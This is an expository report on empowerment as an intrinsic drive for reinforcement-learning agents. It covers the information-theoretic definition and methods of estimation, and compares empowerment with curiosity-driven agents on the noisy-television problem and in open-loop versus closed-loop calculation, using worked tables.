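# How empowerment drives fail in random and deceptive environments

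## What is an empowerment drive, and how is its strength calculated?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. The agent can be a robot, a simulated animal or a program in a grid world. Calculating empowerment requires only a set of actions, a sensor, and the probabilities that link the two. An empowerment drive moves the agent towards states where this measure is high. In simulations, agents with this drive avoid lava, build staircases and swing a pendulum upright without being given a goal, because more of their possible actions would affect what they sense in the resulting states.

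A random or misleading environment can make the empowerment an agent calculates differ from the control it actually has. The size of the difference depends on the method of calculation.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in two 2005 papers. Natural selection works through deaths, and in *Empowerment* they doubted that deaths alone give a small population enough feedback. So they looked for a quantity that an individual could follow during its own life. A bacterium benefits from moving towards sugar, a chimpanzee from gaining status, a person from having money, and an Othello player from keeping many legal moves available. They argued that each of these gives the individual more potential for control. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the companion paper, advises: "everything else being equal, keep your options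 open."

### Actions as messages

The formal model is a loop in which the agent reads its sensor and acts, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next reading. Klyubin and colleagues treated the path from an action to a later reading as a communication channel, in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory. The action is the message sent and the reading is the message received. The message is transmitted successfully if someone could work out the action from the reading alone.

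Empowerment depends on what an agent can sense as well as what it can do. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) described it as information that an organism can imprint on its environment and recapture with its sensors, so an influence that the agent cannot sense adds nothing. One of the 2005 experiments shows this. An agent on an endless grid has five actions (four moves and staying put) and can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits of empowerment. If the grid also contains a box that the agent can push and sense, the value near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now end in the same cell with the box in different positions. When the agent's sensor no longer detects the box, the value returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent still pushes the box exactly as before.

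Empowerment is calculated using standard definitions from information theory. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about X before it is observed. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve.

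Now write A for a sequence of n actions and S′ for the sensor reading after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel from A to S′ that starts in s:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′|A) ]

where all the probabilities are those that hold from state s. The number n is the horizon. The unit is the bit with logarithms to base 2 and the nat with natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

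The bracket on the right is the variety of possible outcomes minus the part of that variety that the actions do not determine. H(S′) is large when the agent could end up in many different situations, and H(S′|A) is large when the outcome is hard to predict even if the action sequence is known. Randomness can raise both terms, so the subtraction avoids counting it as the agent's influence.

The table below shows this for four actions and a single step. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the case in the first row, and the other rows are this report's own calculations. In every row, choosing the four actions with equal probability achieves the maximum.

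| What the four actions do | H(S′) | Uncertainty left once one knows the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads with certainty to its own outcome | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| All lead to the same outcome | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Each reaches its own outcome 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |

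The last column has two zeros, one for a world where nothing ever happens and one for a world where something new happens all the time. Empowerment is zero in both because the agent's choice of action makes no difference. *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012) describes the worst case in a way that covers both worlds, as one where the agent's actions do not affect the probabilities of the outcomes. The bottom row shows the more usual situation. The agent has four actions and some real control, but slips reduce its empowerment by more than two thirds from the maximum of 2 bits.

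The formula also assumes that the agent knows its current state. The primer *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* distinguishes context-free empowerment, which ignores the current state of the environment, from context-dependent empowerment, which an agent needs to choose between actions. Salge and colleagues point out that on an infinite grid, four reliable moves give 2 bits of empowerment to an agent that knows its coordinates and zero to one that has no idea of them, because the second agent cannot predict any sensor reading.

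Maximising over p(a) matters because giving all actions the same probability can understate how much choice an agent has, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) show in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose that 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last action leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is about 0.056 nats, close to the value for an agent with no choice. The maximum is 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2), which reflects the agent's ability to choose either state.

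### The action taken and the actions considered

Empowerment is a property of a state, so a drive also needs a rule for choosing actions. The usual rule is greedy. The agent predicts the state that each available action would lead to and calculates that state's empowerment. It then takes the action that leads to the highest value, and repeats the process in the new state.

The agent acts one step at a time, but to calculate empowerment it considers sequences of probing actions, which it never carries out as sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in their review chapter *Empowerment* that the probabilities p(a) that achieve the maximum are not the probabilities with which the agent acts. For example, an agent may assign half its probing probability to jumping off a cliff, if the fall leads to a distinct state, and still never jump.

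In 2014, Salge and colleagues tested agents in a small block world modelled loosely on the game Minecraft. Each agent had twelve actions, such as moving, taking and placing blocks, and estimated the empowerment of each possible next state from 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions. One type of agent could not climb. It usually stayed on the surface, because digging down would have trapped it in a hole. Yet its calculated empowerment on the surface included all the places below that it could have dug its way to, even though going there would have trapped it. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent can get back.

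### Why death scores zero

The formula doesn't refer to survival. To add a predator to their maze, Klyubin and colleagues needed only one assumption, given in a footnote, that all actions have the same effect once the predator has eaten the agent. This is a death state, and its value is zero, as in the second row of the table. A greedy agent avoids it for the same reason it avoids a dead end, but more strongly, because no state can score lower.

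Salge and colleagues tested this in a world of 5 × 6 × 5 blocks divided by a stream of lava, with the agent on the smaller side. Standing next to lava killed the agent, after which its move commands had no effect. There was no penalty for dying and no reward for crossing. The agent usually picked up a block of earth one cell away from the stream, placed it over the lava and walked across, and it never touched the lava. It built this bridge without planning to, through a series of greedy single steps that looked like foresight. Each step happened because carrying a block gave the agent more options than not carrying one, and placing the block gave it more still.

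Agents in these simulations do act as if they were trying to survive, but this doesn't require a wish to live. A living agent whose actions have no effect has zero empowerment, just like a dead one, and death counts as an outcome like any other while the agent can still choose it. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which is death. From one of the living states, the agent can reach two distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment is 1 bit for every horizon from one step to five. Their figures for equally likely sequences match a state in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other kills it (own calculation). In that case, only one of the 32 five-step sequences leaves the agent alive, but its empowerment is still 1 bit because it can choose between being alive and being dead. The greedy rule protects the agent by comparing the possible next states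 and avoiding the one with zero empowerment. The empowerment of the agent's current state need not be any lower because death is one step away.

### Ways of calculating the value

In a world without noise, H(S′|A) is zero, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor readings the agent can reach in n steps. In the 10 × 10 maze of Klyubin and colleagues, ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. It is highest roughly where the average distance to all other cells is smallest, so the agent can find the centre of the maze without a map of shortest paths.

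The number of action sequences to check grows quickly. Twelve actions over 15 steps make about 15 million billion sequences (own calculation), so the agents in the block world sampled 1,000 of them. In a world without noise, such a sample can only underestimate the number of reachable places, because every place it finds is reachable but it misses some that are hard to reach.

Counting no longer works when there is noise. The standard tool is then the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published in 1972. It searches for the best input probabilities as follows.

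1. Start with equal probabilities for all action sequences.
2. For each sequence, calculate how far its own distribution of outcomes departs from the average distribution over all sequences. The measure of departure is d = Σ p(s′|a) ln [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ].
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by e to the power d, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Repeat until the average of d, weighted by the current probabilities, stops changing. That average is the empowerment in nats.

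Each pass raises the probability of sequences with distinctive outcomes and lowers that of sequences that duplicate many others. In the example with 100 actions, the action with a unique outcome starts at 1% and has d = ln 100, so its weight grows a hundredfold, while the weights of the other 99 barely change. After rescaling, that action has probability one half and the other 99 share the rest. This single pass reaches the maximum of 0.69 nats (own calculation). Most channels need more passes of the same procedure.

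The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every sequence. For continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, Jung and colleagues replaced the sums by random samples from Gaussian distributions, at a cost that grows with the square of the number of action sequences. Salge and colleagues found a cheaper route. They approximated the world near the current state as a linear channel, S′ = TA + Z, where the matrix T converts actions into changes of state and Z is Gaussian noise. Such a channel has a known capacity. In one dimension, with T a single number t, it is

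E = ½ log₂ (1 + t²P/N)

where N is the variance of the noise and P caps the average squared size of the action. With t = 1, P = 3 and N = 1 the agent has 1 bit; cut the noise to N = 0.2 and it has 2 bits (own calculation). With several dimensions, a standard decomposition of T gives a set of independent channels, and a second algorithm divides P among them in the best way. Let N go to zero and the value goes to infinity, since infinitely fine differences between actions would then all be visible. So the method cannot do without a figure for the noise, and somebody has to supply it.

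Neither method suits an agent that sees through a camera and whose possible actions are too many to list. The variational bound is the alternative, and it approaches the channel from the other end. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write it as H(A) − H(A|S′), the form that Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, use. The second term is the uncertainty about the action for someone who has seen only the result. Calculating it exactly requires the true probability of each action given each outcome. Instead, one trains a model q to guess the action from the outcome, and uses

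I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(A|S′)

The inequality holds for any q because the gap between the two sides is the average divergence of q's guesses from the true probabilities, and a divergence is never negative. The gap shrinks as the guesses improve. With the four reliable actions from before, a model that always gives the right action a probability of 1 yields the full 2 bits, and one that gives it 0.9 yields 1.85 bits. If the outcomes are pure chance, the best guess is a quarter for each action and the bound is 0 (own calculations). The same inequality holds when the model guesses which option the agent was following instead of which single action it took. An option is a policy with a stopping condition, such as "go to that corner".

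The bound is a lower limit on control only within the process that produced the outcomes. If a simulator produced them, the bound applies to control within the simulator.

### What the definition leaves open

The empowerment formula leaves four choices to the designer, the first of which is whether to use open-loop or closed-loop action sequences. An open-loop sequence is fixed in advance, and the agent would carry it out regardless of what happens along the way. In a closed-loop sequence, each step depends on what the agent has observed so far. Nearly all the early work is open-loop because the mathematics is much simpler, and Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that the difference would be small in most scenarios.

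The calculation must also account for noise. Jung and colleagues added a little artificial noise to simulators that had none, since every state would otherwise have scored the maximum. A Gaussian channel with the same noise level everywhere lowers empowerment by the same amount in predictable and chaotic states. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* extends the method to let noise vary with the state. In its simulations, agents began to avoid collisions because interacting with another agent whose behaviour they could not predict lowered their empowerment.

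How far ahead the calculation looks also matters. In their pendulum experiments, Salge and colleagues varied the length of the time step in the calculation without changing the pendulum's physics. For every level of motor power they tried, some time step led the pendulum to swing up and come to rest upright. With other time steps, pendulums of similar power kept oscillating or never left the bottom.

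The probabilities have to come from a model of the world. The agent at the lava stream had an exact model because its designers gave it the rules. An agent that learns its model can only approximate its own empowerment, and the errors affect where it goes. Salge and colleagues note that a region can look noisy merely because the agent has barely explored it. If the agent stays away for that reason, it will not collect the data that would correct the mistake.

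## How do curiosity and empowerment respond to the same noisy television?

Unlike an empowerment drive, prediction-error curiosity draws an agent towards whatever looks noisy. It rewards the agent for failing to predict its observations, which sends the agent where its model of the world is worst. This usually works well, because each visit improves the model, the reward there falls, and the agent moves on. It fails when observations stay unpredictable however often the agent returns. The standard example is a noisy television, which *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2010 example of an agent stuck staring at static on a screen.

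### Why randomness keeps earning reward

The curiosity reward for one step is the surprisal of what the agent sees next:

r = −log₂ p(x′ | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, and p is the probability that the agent's model gave x′ beforehand. The agent earns 1 bit if p was 1/2, 4 bits if p was 1/16, and nothing if p was 1.

Two screens can each show 16 pictures. The fixed screen always shows the same picture, and the random screen shows one chosen at random at every step. An agent starts by giving each picture a probability of 1/16. It then updates each probability by adding one to the number of times it has seen that picture and dividing by the total number of observations plus 16. At the fixed screen, the reward starts at 4 bits and falls to 0.91 bits after 16 observations and 0.02 bits after 1,000. At the random screen, the average reward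 starts at 4 bits and never falls below that (own calculations). More data cannot lower it because the initial probabilities were already correct.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that if transitions are random, even an agent with a perfect model expects a reward equal to the transition's entropy. The agent will therefore seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

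*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the problem by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent gathers more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so more data doesn't reduce it. Surprisal includes both, but only epistemic uncertainty is a good reason to revisit a place.

This can happen even when the environment isn't truly random. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or a restricted view of the world can have the same effect. A television that plays through a long fixed playlist would keep an agent watching if the agent couldn't remember the order.

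### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues ran purely curious agents in dozens of video games and did not observe the trap there, so they built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal, sees only images, and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and none for anything else. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

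The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They compared two ways of turning an image into features for the model to predict. Random features come from a network that keeps its random starting weights, so they can reflect anything in the image. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive images. These features tend to omit anything that doesn't help identify the action, so in principle they should leave out noise that the agent can't influence.

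The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, although agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough. The evidence comes from learning curves, which by default average three runs and show the direction of the effect better than its size.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) identifies the remote control as the weak point of inverse-dynamics features. This is probably because a changed picture is the best evidence that the agent pressed the button. A network trained to predict the agent's action must encode the screen, so the screen's random content gets into the features too. If the television changed channels by itself, encoding the screen would not help the network predict the action.

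Researchers still build tests around such a button. *CIG* (2026) adds a button like this to three kinds of test world, including a maze where an action unrelated to the task randomly changes the wall colours. The paper calls this distractor "controllable" because the agent can change the colours at any time, though it can't predict the new ones.

Another curiosity method changes what the agent has to predict. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) reward the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network given the current observation. The network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the prediction target isn't random. With 16 fixed pictures, the reward should fade once the predictor has learned the output for each one. Noise that rarely repeats is harder to handle because almost every observation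 is new.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, tested random network distillation (RND) with noise of this kind. Their maze has four rooms on an 11 × 11 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other rooms, an extra sensor value changes to a random number between 0 and 11 at every step, while everywhere else it stays at zero. The agent cannot influence the value.

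One agent received the RND bonus plus a reward for reaching the goal, and learned with PPO, a standard algorithm. The other learned with Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (SGCRL). It received no reward and moved towards states that were close to the goal in its learned representation. The PPO agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent, even after it had found the goal.

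The noise had a much smaller effect on success. Without noise, SGCRL reached the goal in 98% of episodes and PPO with RND in 90%. Noise lowered these rates by about 8% and 11% respectively.

Bastankhah and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of grid cells that an agent visited in 300,000 steps. Coverage for PPO with RND was 0.82 in the plain maze and 0.91 in the noisy one, while SGCRL's fell from 0.90 to 0.36. The noisy maze has 371 cells instead of 121, which fits a noisy room of 25 cells with 11 layers each (own calculation). An agent that stands still in that room "visits" one layer after another as the noise value jumps, so high coverage largely reflects time spent there. The test confirms that noise attracts agents with a novelty bonus, but it provides little evidence about empowerment, since SGCRL pursues a given goal and doesn't measure its own influence.

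### The same television under exact empowerment

Suppose a television has 16 channels and a button that picks one at random, possibly the one already showing. The agent can press the button or leave it alone. Even with a perfect model, a curious agent receives 4 bits of reward for every press, forever.

Empowerment depends on how well one can infer the agent's action from the next picture. If the agent leaves the button alone, the picture stays the same. If it presses the button, the picture changes 15 times out of 16. The agent must therefore have pressed if the picture changed, but either action can leave it unchanged. It doesn't matter which new picture appears, because a press makes all 15 equally likely.

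Information theorists call this a Z-channel: one input always gives the same output, and the other input sometimes gives that output too. If ε is the chance that a press leaves the picture unchanged, the capacity is

C = log₂ [ 1 + (1 − ε) ε^(ε/(1−ε)) ]

With ε = 1/16, this comes to log₂ 1.78, or about 0.83 bits. The agent's probing actions reach this maximum when about 47% of them are presses. At that rate, uncertainty about the picture, H(S′), is 2.70 bits, of which 1.87 bits remain once the action is known. Empowerment is the difference between the two (own calculations).

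If a dial replaces the button and lets the agent reliably select any channel, the agent has 16 distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The table compares the two televisions for different numbers of channels (own calculations).

| Channels | Surprise per press of the random button | Empowerment with the random button | Empowerment with the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
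| 4 | 2 bits | 0.56 bits | 2 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.83 bits | 4 bits |
| 256 | 8 bits | 0.98 bits | 8 bits |

Adding channels to the random television raises the surprise without limit, but its empowerment stays below 1 bit. The agent has only two actions, and an outcome can carry at most 1 bit of information about a choice between two. A longer horizon leaves empowerment at 0.83 bits, because all 16 channels are equally likely after one or more presses, and the final picture indicates only whether the agent pressed at all.

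The two drives rank the televisions in opposite order. Once a curious agent has learned the dial, it can predict every picture and earns nothing from turning it, but it still earns 4 bits from each press of the random button. An empowerment drive assigns 4 bits to the dial and 0.83 to the button. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states the agent can bring about. That number is 16 for the dial and 1.78 for the random button.

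The random button still adds some empowerment. Suppose an agent can make four reliable moves or stay where it is, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. If it can also press the random button from there, the value rises to 2.53 bits; with the dial instead, it rises to 4.32 bits (own calculations). A greedy agent would therefore prefer a spot within reach of the random button to an otherwise identical spot elsewhere. Once there, however, it has no reason to press the button, because its empowerment is the same whichever picture is showing. A curious agent, by contrast, gets its reward from pressing the button.

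If the television is already on and changes by itself, pressing the button and leaving it alone have the same effect, so empowerment is zero. Burda and colleagues accidentally created a similar situation when they had curious agents play both sides of the video game Pong. The rallies became so long that the game's emulator broke, cycling through random background colours and no longer responding to actions. A curious agent would find plenty of surprise in that state, but its empowerment there is zero, as it is in a death state.

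Bastankhah and colleagues also tried an extra dimension that the agent could move along freely but didn't need to use to reach the goal. PPO with RND visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, and SGCRL visited about 40%. They treated the dimension as a distraction, but an empowerment drive would count it as real control because it multiplies the states that the agent can reach. The empowerment formula doesn't measure whether this sort of control is worth having.

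### The term on which the drives disagree

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a search for varied observations under the constraint that they remain controllable. In the empowerment formula, H(S′) measures the variety, and subtracting H(S′|A) imposes the constraint.

A curious agent with a perfect model earns an average reward of H(S′|A), because only the part of the next state it doesn't control can still surprise it. Empowerment subtracts this same quantity. At the random television, 4 bits of uncertainty remain after a press, so the curious agent earns an average reward of 4 bits, while empowerment is reduced by 4 bits.

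Kiefer compares empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle, a drive to take as varied a path as possible through actions and states. The reward for each step is αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s,a), where s is the current state, S′ is the next state, and α and β are weights chosen by the designer. If β is positive, every press of the random button adds 4β bits to the reward, which can lead the agent to seek out the television. If β is negative, the random outcome reduces the reward, so the agent may avoid the television, and the drive approximates empowerment. Kiefer notes that the published experiments set β to zero by default, so those agents maximised the variety of their actions and ignored random outcomes.

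All this assumes a perfect model. While a curious agent is still learning, some of its reward comes from things it could learn but hasn't yet, and that part leads it to useful discoveries. The empowerment formula has no term for what the agent has yet to learn.

### Noise beside the agent and noise in its way

An agent driven by empowerment ignores or avoids noise depending on whether the noise obscures the effects of its actions. Suppose the agent can switch a lamp on or off and see the result, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. A television showing static next to the lamp doesn't change this, because the agent can still see whether the lamp is on. If the television hides the lamp half the time, the agent's empowerment drops to 0.5 bits (own calculation), and the agent will favour places where the lamp stays visible.

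In the collision experiment in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, noise gets in the agent's way. Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents on a flat surface. The test agent accelerated constantly and could only choose how far to turn, up to 45 degrees either way. The other agent started at a fixed point, facing the test agent's half of the area, and behaved in one of three ways. The unpredictable version turned at random at every step. The predictable version went straight ahead, and the test agent's model included this. The immovable version stayed put, but other agents bounced off it.

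The researchers calculated four-step empowerment from many starting positions. With five possible turns at each step, there were 625 action sequences, and the researchers simulated each one 10 times. From the 6,250 results, they worked out how strongly the turns were related to the test agent's final position and speed, and how much variation the turns left unexplained.

Empowerment was constant wherever the agents could not meet. It fell substantially where a collision with the unpredictable agent was possible but not certain. The drop was much smaller with the predictable agent and only slight with the immovable one. But if the two agents overlapped at the start, the bounce pushed them apart, and the extra speed let the test agent reach more places. This made its empowerment higher there than elsewhere, though by a smaller margin when the other agent moved at random.

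The test agent then moved greedily towards higher empowerment. Most of its paths ended in a collision when the other agent was predictable, but only three did when the other agent was unpredictable. The drive made the test agent avoid noise, so it avoided collisions only when they came with noise.

The method measures only linear relations between turns and results, so it can classify a sharp but perfectly regular bounce as noise. But this error can affect all three versions, so it is unlikely to explain the large difference between the random agent and the straight-moving one.

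Salge and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the test agent's model. An agent that follows strict rules is a source of noise for anyone who doesn't know them. They speculate that avoiding such an agent preserves empowerment in the short run, while dealing with it could improve the model and raise empowerment later. A greedy empowerment agent would avoid both a learnable neighbour and a random one, whereas a curious agent would approach both and eventually lose interest in the learnable one.

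### Can a learned estimate ignore noise too?

The collision experiment calculated empowerment from a simulator. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) tested whether an agent that learns its own estimate from experience can also ignore noise. In the version they tested, an acting network chooses the actions and a guessing network tries to reconstruct them from the final observation. The agent gets more reward when the guesses are accurate and the acting network could easily have chosen other actions. This reward is based on the variational bound, with the guessing network as q.

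Their distractor test took place in a 25 × 25 grid world with four rooms. Without distractors, the agent reached 6.0 nats of empowerment, equivalent to about 403 reachable places, with paths of 25 steps. The researchers then added two randomly moving objects that the agent could see but that had no effect on it. The agent reached the same empowerment.

In this test the noise was independent of the agent's actions. In a second environment, the agent's actions triggered the noise, as the channel button does. The agent saw a pair of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection of 60,000 images. It could raise or lower either digit by one, wrapping around between 9 and 0, or leave both unchanged. The environment then showed a randomly chosen image of the selected digit, so the agent controlled which digit appeared but not the handwriting. The 100 possible pairs of digits correspond to 60,000²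 possible pairs of images.

With paths of 10 actions, the agent reached 4.6 nats, which Gregor and colleagues convert to 99.5 states. Ten actions are just enough to get from any pair to any other, so the maximum is ln 100 ≈ 4.605 nats. The 99.5 is less exact than it looks, because a rounded 4.6 fits anything from about 95 states to the full 100 (own calculations). Even 95 states would mean that the agent had learned to tell almost all the pairs apart and had attributed almost none of the handwriting to its own actions.

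Prediction-error curiosity would do badly here. There are about 6,000 images for each digit, so even a perfect model for predicting the exact image would still have a surprise of about 8.7 nats whenever the environment draws a new one (own calculation). That is nearly twice the total empowerment available to the agent.

Both tests were made easier by showing the moving objects on separate layers of the agent's input, so the network didn't have to work out which parts of the image belonged to them. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) sets a harder test by placing videos behind a simulated robot. Some of the videos show recorded movements of a similar robot, which looks controllable but isn't. The digit result also comes from an empowerment estimate that worked well, and other estimates can wrongly attribute random changes to the agent.

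### Exploration without a television

A drive that ignores noise may also fail to explore. Gregor and colleagues found this problem in a simpler version of their method, in which a network had to guess which option the agent was following. When the agent entered a new area, the network guessed badly because it had no experience there. The agent therefore received a low reward, whereas a curious agent would have received a high one, and it learned to avoid places that could have given it new options.

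Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, compared the two drives more directly. Their curious agent earned a reward when a network compressed and restored its current observation poorly, a sign of novelty. Their empowerment-inspired agent used two networks to predict the next observation, one of which also received the agent's action as input. The reward was how much this extra input improved the prediction. A baseline agent received only the reward for completing the task.

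The abstract mentions four grid worlds, but the paper reports results for three. The table gives the number of frames each agent needed to complete the task reliably, averaged over ten runs. Massari and colleagues counted a run that never succeeded as 10 million frames.

| Grid world | Baseline | Curious agent | Empowerment-inspired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms joined by closed doors | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
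| Locked door and a key | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Corridor with a hidden key and a ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

In the three rooms, both drives did far better than the baseline, and curiosity was about twice as fast as empowerment. With the locked door, the differences were not statistically significant until Massari and colleagues removed one unusual run, after which the curious agent outperformed the other two. In the corridor, the empowerment-inspired agent was fastest.

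The corridor result is weaker evidence of a difference from the baseline than of a difference from the curious agent. The researchers used one-sided tests and chose the direction after looking at the training curves, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The comparison with the baseline would go from p = 0.041 to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the comparison with the curious agent would go from p = 0.001 to about 0.002 and remain significant.

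The empowerment-inspired reward is also only loosely related to empowerment. It measures the influence of the actions the agent takes, one step at a time, and its link to the empowerment formula depends on three assumptions stated in the paper. The results are still some evidence that a reward based on influence can help an agent explore, which Schmidhuber had given reasons to doubt.

Massari and colleagues describe no source of noise in any of these worlds, so the curious agent had nothing to get stuck on. A screen of static would probably have affected the two agents differently. Static is hard to compress however often the agent sees it, so the curious agent's reward would stay high. Knowing the action would not help to predict the static, so the empowerment-inspired agent would get almost no reward from it, provided its two networks had learned equally well.

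## Why do fixed action sequences understate control when outcomes are random?

In the collision experiment, the test agent's empowerment was calculated from 625 sequences of turns, each fixed before the first step. If the other agent veered towards it, none of the sequences could change in response. By watching and reacting, the test agent might therefore have kept some of the control that this open-loop calculation counted as lost near its unpredictable neighbour.

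Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, compare this kind of calculation to a robot that tries to cross a windy bridge blindfolded, following a plan it made at the start. The blindfold applies only to the probing actions. When the agent really moves, it looks around before every step and chooses again. But it chooses by comparing what it could achieve blindfolded from each next state, so it may avoid a bridge that it could cross safely.

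### What a script leaves out

An open-loop sequence works like a script. The probability of each action can depend on the starting state and on the earlier actions, but on nothing the agent observes in between:

π(aₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, s₀)

The calculation can treat the whole script as one large action, which is why the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm handles it without any changes. In closed-loop probing, the observations made so far also count:

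π(aₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, s₀, s₁, …, sₜ)

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives an example from planning in general. A short route contains an obstacle that blocks either the left or the right passage, with equal probability. An open-loop planner scores only fixed sequences of actions, such as "enter, then left" and "enter, then right", and each of these succeeds half the time. The plan "enter, then take whichever passage is open" always succeeds, but the planner never scores it because it isn't a fixed sequence.

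There is a limit to how much looking can help. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* measures control as the reduction in uncertainty about a system's state, ΔH, and proves that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, maximum) + I(X;C)

where X is the state before the controller acts and I(X;C) is the information about X available to the controller. Each bit of information gained by looking buys at most one extra bit of reduction. In the example with the two passages, a script leaves the result exactly as uncertain as the obstacle's position was, so its reduction is zero. An agent that sees the obstacle clearly gathers 1 bit and makes the result certain, a reduction of 1 bit. If its eyes are right only 90% of the time, it gathers 0.53 bits and reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits (own calculations). Where the agent already knows everything that will happen, looking adds nothing.

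### A path with gates

The following example, constructed for this report, shows how fast the error can grow. A path has n gates. At each gate a light shows red or blue at random, and the agent must press the button of the same colour. Pressing the wrong button kills the agent. After the last gate the path forks, and the agent walks to one of two goals.

A script contains n button presses and a turn at the fork. Whatever the presses are, each has an even chance of matching its light, so every script survives with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the agent survives, its final observation reveals which turn the script contained. If it dies, the observation reveals nothing, because death looks the same for both turns. With the two turns equally likely, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the turn and still has 1 bit after a death. Empowerment is the average uncertainty removed:

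E = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) × 1 = 2⁻ⁿ bits

This is the capacity of what information theorists call an erasure channel, where a message either arrives intact or disappears.

An agent that reacts to each light presses the matching button every time and always reaches the goal it chose. Choosing between the two goals gives it 1 bit of control, however many gates there are. The closed-loop maximum is actually log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because the agent could also choose to die by pressing a wrong button, but the table counts only the choice between goals. The table's last column is for an agent that misreads one light in ten.

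| Gates | Empowerment with scripts | Reacting, perfect sight | Reacting, one light in ten misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.90 bits |
| 3 | 0.125 bits | 1 bit | 0.73 bits |
| 6 | 0.016 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 10 | 0.001 bits | 1 bit | 0.35 bits |

The error changes where the agent goes. Suppose it stands between a path with three gates and a lamp that it can switch on and off. A television hides the lamp 80% of the time, so the lamp offers 0.2 bits of control. An agent that estimates its control using fixed action sequences values the path at 0.125 bits and prefers the lamp, while an agent that accounts for its ability to react to outcomes prefers the path. The first agent would never start down the path on its own, but if someone carried it past the gates, it would have good reason to continue, because its estimate would double at each one, from 0.125 bits to 0.25,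 0.5 and finally 1 bit.

### Options in place of scripts

Gregor and colleagues replaced scripts with options. Each option Ω has its own policy π(a | s, Ω), which chooses an action in light of the current state s, and a special action that ends the option and gives the final state s_f. Their objective has the same form as the original one, with the option in place of the action sequence:

I(Ω; s_f | s₀) = H(s_f | s₀) − H(s_f | Ω, s₀)

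On the path with gates, two options are enough for the full bit: "match the lights, then turn left" and "match the lights, then turn right".

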